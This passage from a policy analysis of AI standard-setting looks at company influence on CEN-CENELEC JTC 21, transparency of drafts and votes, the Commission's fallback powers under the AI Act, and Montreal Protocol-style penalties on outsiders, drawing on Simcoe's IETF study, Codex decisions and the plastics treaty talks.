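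Whether a committee meets a cap depends on how it categorizes participants. On Corporate Europe Observatory's list of people on JTC 21, companies alone would meet a limit of one half but exceed one third, and companies and consultancies counted together would exceed both. This is only an illustration, because the list covers the experts who draft standards, while ANSI's rule covers the members who approve them. To apply a cap, a committee would also need to know whom its consultants work for, and JTC 21 does not record even its experts' employers.

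The EU funds the four civil society and small-business organisations, which have no vote, rather than capping companies. CEN and CENELEC describe a joint proposal by the four organisations for reforms to make their participation more effective.

Some evidence suggests that a committee's make-up affects how it works. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) covers the work of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, between 1993 and 2003. The IETF publishes some documents as standards and others only as ideas, through the same process. Simcoe used the documents published as ideas to estimate how long publication takes when there is little to fight over.

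Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to agree on a standard. Private-sector participation grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, so the typical standard took roughly eight months longer. Simcoe attributes the delay to companies competing to have their own technology chosen. Proposals from academics and non-profits took three to six months longer than others, so replacing company experts with academics might not speed up a committee.

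The study measured speed, and a slower standard may still be better. De Vries cites research by El Osrouti that followed four standards over time and found that participant diversity had hardly any effect. Products already in use, certification practices and interventions by core participants mattered more. Four cases are too few to settle the question, but they are a reason not to expect much from balance alone.

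### Publishing drafts, positions and employers

Simcoe could measure the effect of companies because the IETF works in the open. Nobody can repeat the study on JTC 21, where the same information is confidential. Publishing only the drafts, as the EU code's chairs did, shows what changed but not who asked for it. Outsiders can't judge influence without the drafts, the dated positions participants took, and the names of their employers.

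The public can identify the opponents of some Codex decisions but not others. The 2012 ballot was secret, so the public cannot tell which governments decided a two-vote result. In 2023 the American report named the 17 members, counting the EU as one, that declared sustained opposition to adopting the zilpaterol limits, so readers can check whether those governments later apply them. The equivalent for AI would be to record which delegations opposed a clause and compare that list with the states that ratify.

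Openness can make compromise harder because delegates may look weak if they abandon a position they stated in public. The plastics negotiators moved to informal meetings in 2026 after their talks stalled, and some supporters of a strong treaty complained of being shut out (Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*).

Publishing participants' employers would not disclose what anyone said, and it would help show when one company is represented in several national delegations. The main objections are privacy and the possibility that some experts would stay away.

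### Keeping a public fallback

A reluctant participant can benefit from delay when the alternative to an agreed text is no text. The EU has several ways to change that. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs the EU's relations with the standards bodies, lets a member state or the European Parliament lodge a *formal objection* if it thinks a standard does not satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission, which also checks each finished standard itself, can then refuse to cite the standard, restrict its legal effect or withdraw it.

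Those checks stop a weak standard from gaining legal force, but they do not supply a better one. Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself if two conditions are met. The standards bodies must have refused its request, missed the deadline, or delivered something that does not match the request or neglects fundamental rights. The Commission must also not have cited a suitable standard and not expect to within a reasonable time. Companies that follow the specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a harmonised standard. The Act gave the Commission a similar power to set common rules for general-purpose models if nobody produced an adequate code of practice.

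The earlier worked example shows why such a power can matter even if nobody uses it. Five parties with ideal levels of 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9 could agree on nothing above 4 because the alternative was no rule. If the Commission would instead impose a rule at 5 when they failed to agree, the least ambitious party would accept anything up to 5, and the three most ambitious would accept nothing below it. All five could then agree only on 5, so no party would gain by stalling.

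However, the fallback also limits the agreed text. If the Commission's rule would be at 3, the agreed text would stay at 3, so companies have as much reason to lobby the Commission as the committee. The threat of a Commission rule works only on participants it would bind, such as companies selling high-risk systems in the EU, and not on governments outside the EU.

The threat of common specifications must also be credible. A missed deadline is one of the conditions for them, but when JTC 21 missed its first deadline, the Commission gave it more time. The Commission had good reason to do so, because it relies on the committee's experts and would need similar knowledge to write the specifications itself. A participant that wanted to delay the standards would still have learned that missing a deadline leads to an extension.

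The Commission can act as the neutral participant who ends the contest in Farrell and Simcoe's model. They mention a government agency that must choose by a fixed date but will accept the industry's recommendation if it arrives in time. The Commission can also choose, but it has no fixed date for doing so.

### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, made staying outside expensive. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from countries that had not joined, and later stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country could avoid these restrictions without joining if it showed that it met the protocol's limits.

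A second rule kept the protocol from taking effect without the main users. It required at least 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. The Council of Europe's treaty requires only a minimum number of ratifications, so it could enter into force without any major AI producer.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, though its trade restrictions were probably not the only reason. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to help developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and China and India joined over the next two years. Companies had begun to develop substitutes, which made the limits cheaper to accept.

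In the worked example, the least ambitious party would rather have no rule than accept a text at 6. If the others will adopt that text anyway, a penalty for staying out equivalent to two points on the scale would be enough to persuade it to accept. Protection would then be 6, compared with at most 4 under the diluted text.

This design would be harder to use for AI. Customs officers can inspect a refrigerator, but a model can reach users through the internet, and governments may struggle to tell where or how a developer trained it. The Montreal Protocol's first members included the United States and the European Community, which were among the largest producers and markets, so outsiders needed to trade with them. The most likely outsiders for AI are the United States and China, which have the leading producers. Countries that excluded them would lose access to the best systems, and both governments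 could retaliate.

The closest existing measure is the EU's AI Act. A company must comply with it to sell AI products in the EU, whether or not its government has joined any treaty. The Act regulates the company's products in Europe, but it doesn't penalize the company's government or give it any reason to adopt the same rules at home.

### Lost experts, walk-outs and rival forums

Opponents of strict process rules fear that the people who know most will leave. Companies from outside the EU form the majority in several ETSI committees, and de Vries argues that excluding them would only move the work to another body. ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank, made a similar argument about ETSI, which has member companies from more than 60 countries. ETSI (2022) welcomed a stronger role for national bodies in decisions, as long as the wider membership could keep helping to draft standards. The 2022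 regulation largely follows this division, which keeps the expertise but leaves companies with most of their influence over the wording.

Others object that a majority can adopt a rule that members it needs then refuse to follow. After the ractopamine vote, the EU and countries including China, Russia and India said they would keep their own policies, according to The Cattle Site's *EU Stands Firm on Ractopamine after Codex Decision*. A voting rule in the plastics talks might likewise produce limits on production that the largest producers never accept. Consensus can also lose members, because a text that satisfies the most reluctant states can be unacceptable to the most ambitious. The EU, for example, has said it cannot accept a plastics treaty that deals only with waste.

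Participants can also choose a friendlier forum before any vote takes place. Simcoe describes a model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which companies take a proposal to the most sympathetic body whose approval will still convince users. The IETF has few competitors, which limits forum shopping. AI companies have more choice. OpenAI, for example, prefers industry consortia to ISO and IEC.

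How much a standards body would lose by adopting stricter rules therefore depends on what it can offer that its rivals cannot. If SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, capped the number of company experts, companies could publish similar guidance through a consortium and lose little. JTC 21's standards can bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which no consortium's guidance can do, so JTC 21 could require its experts to name their employers and clients with less risk that the experts would leave.
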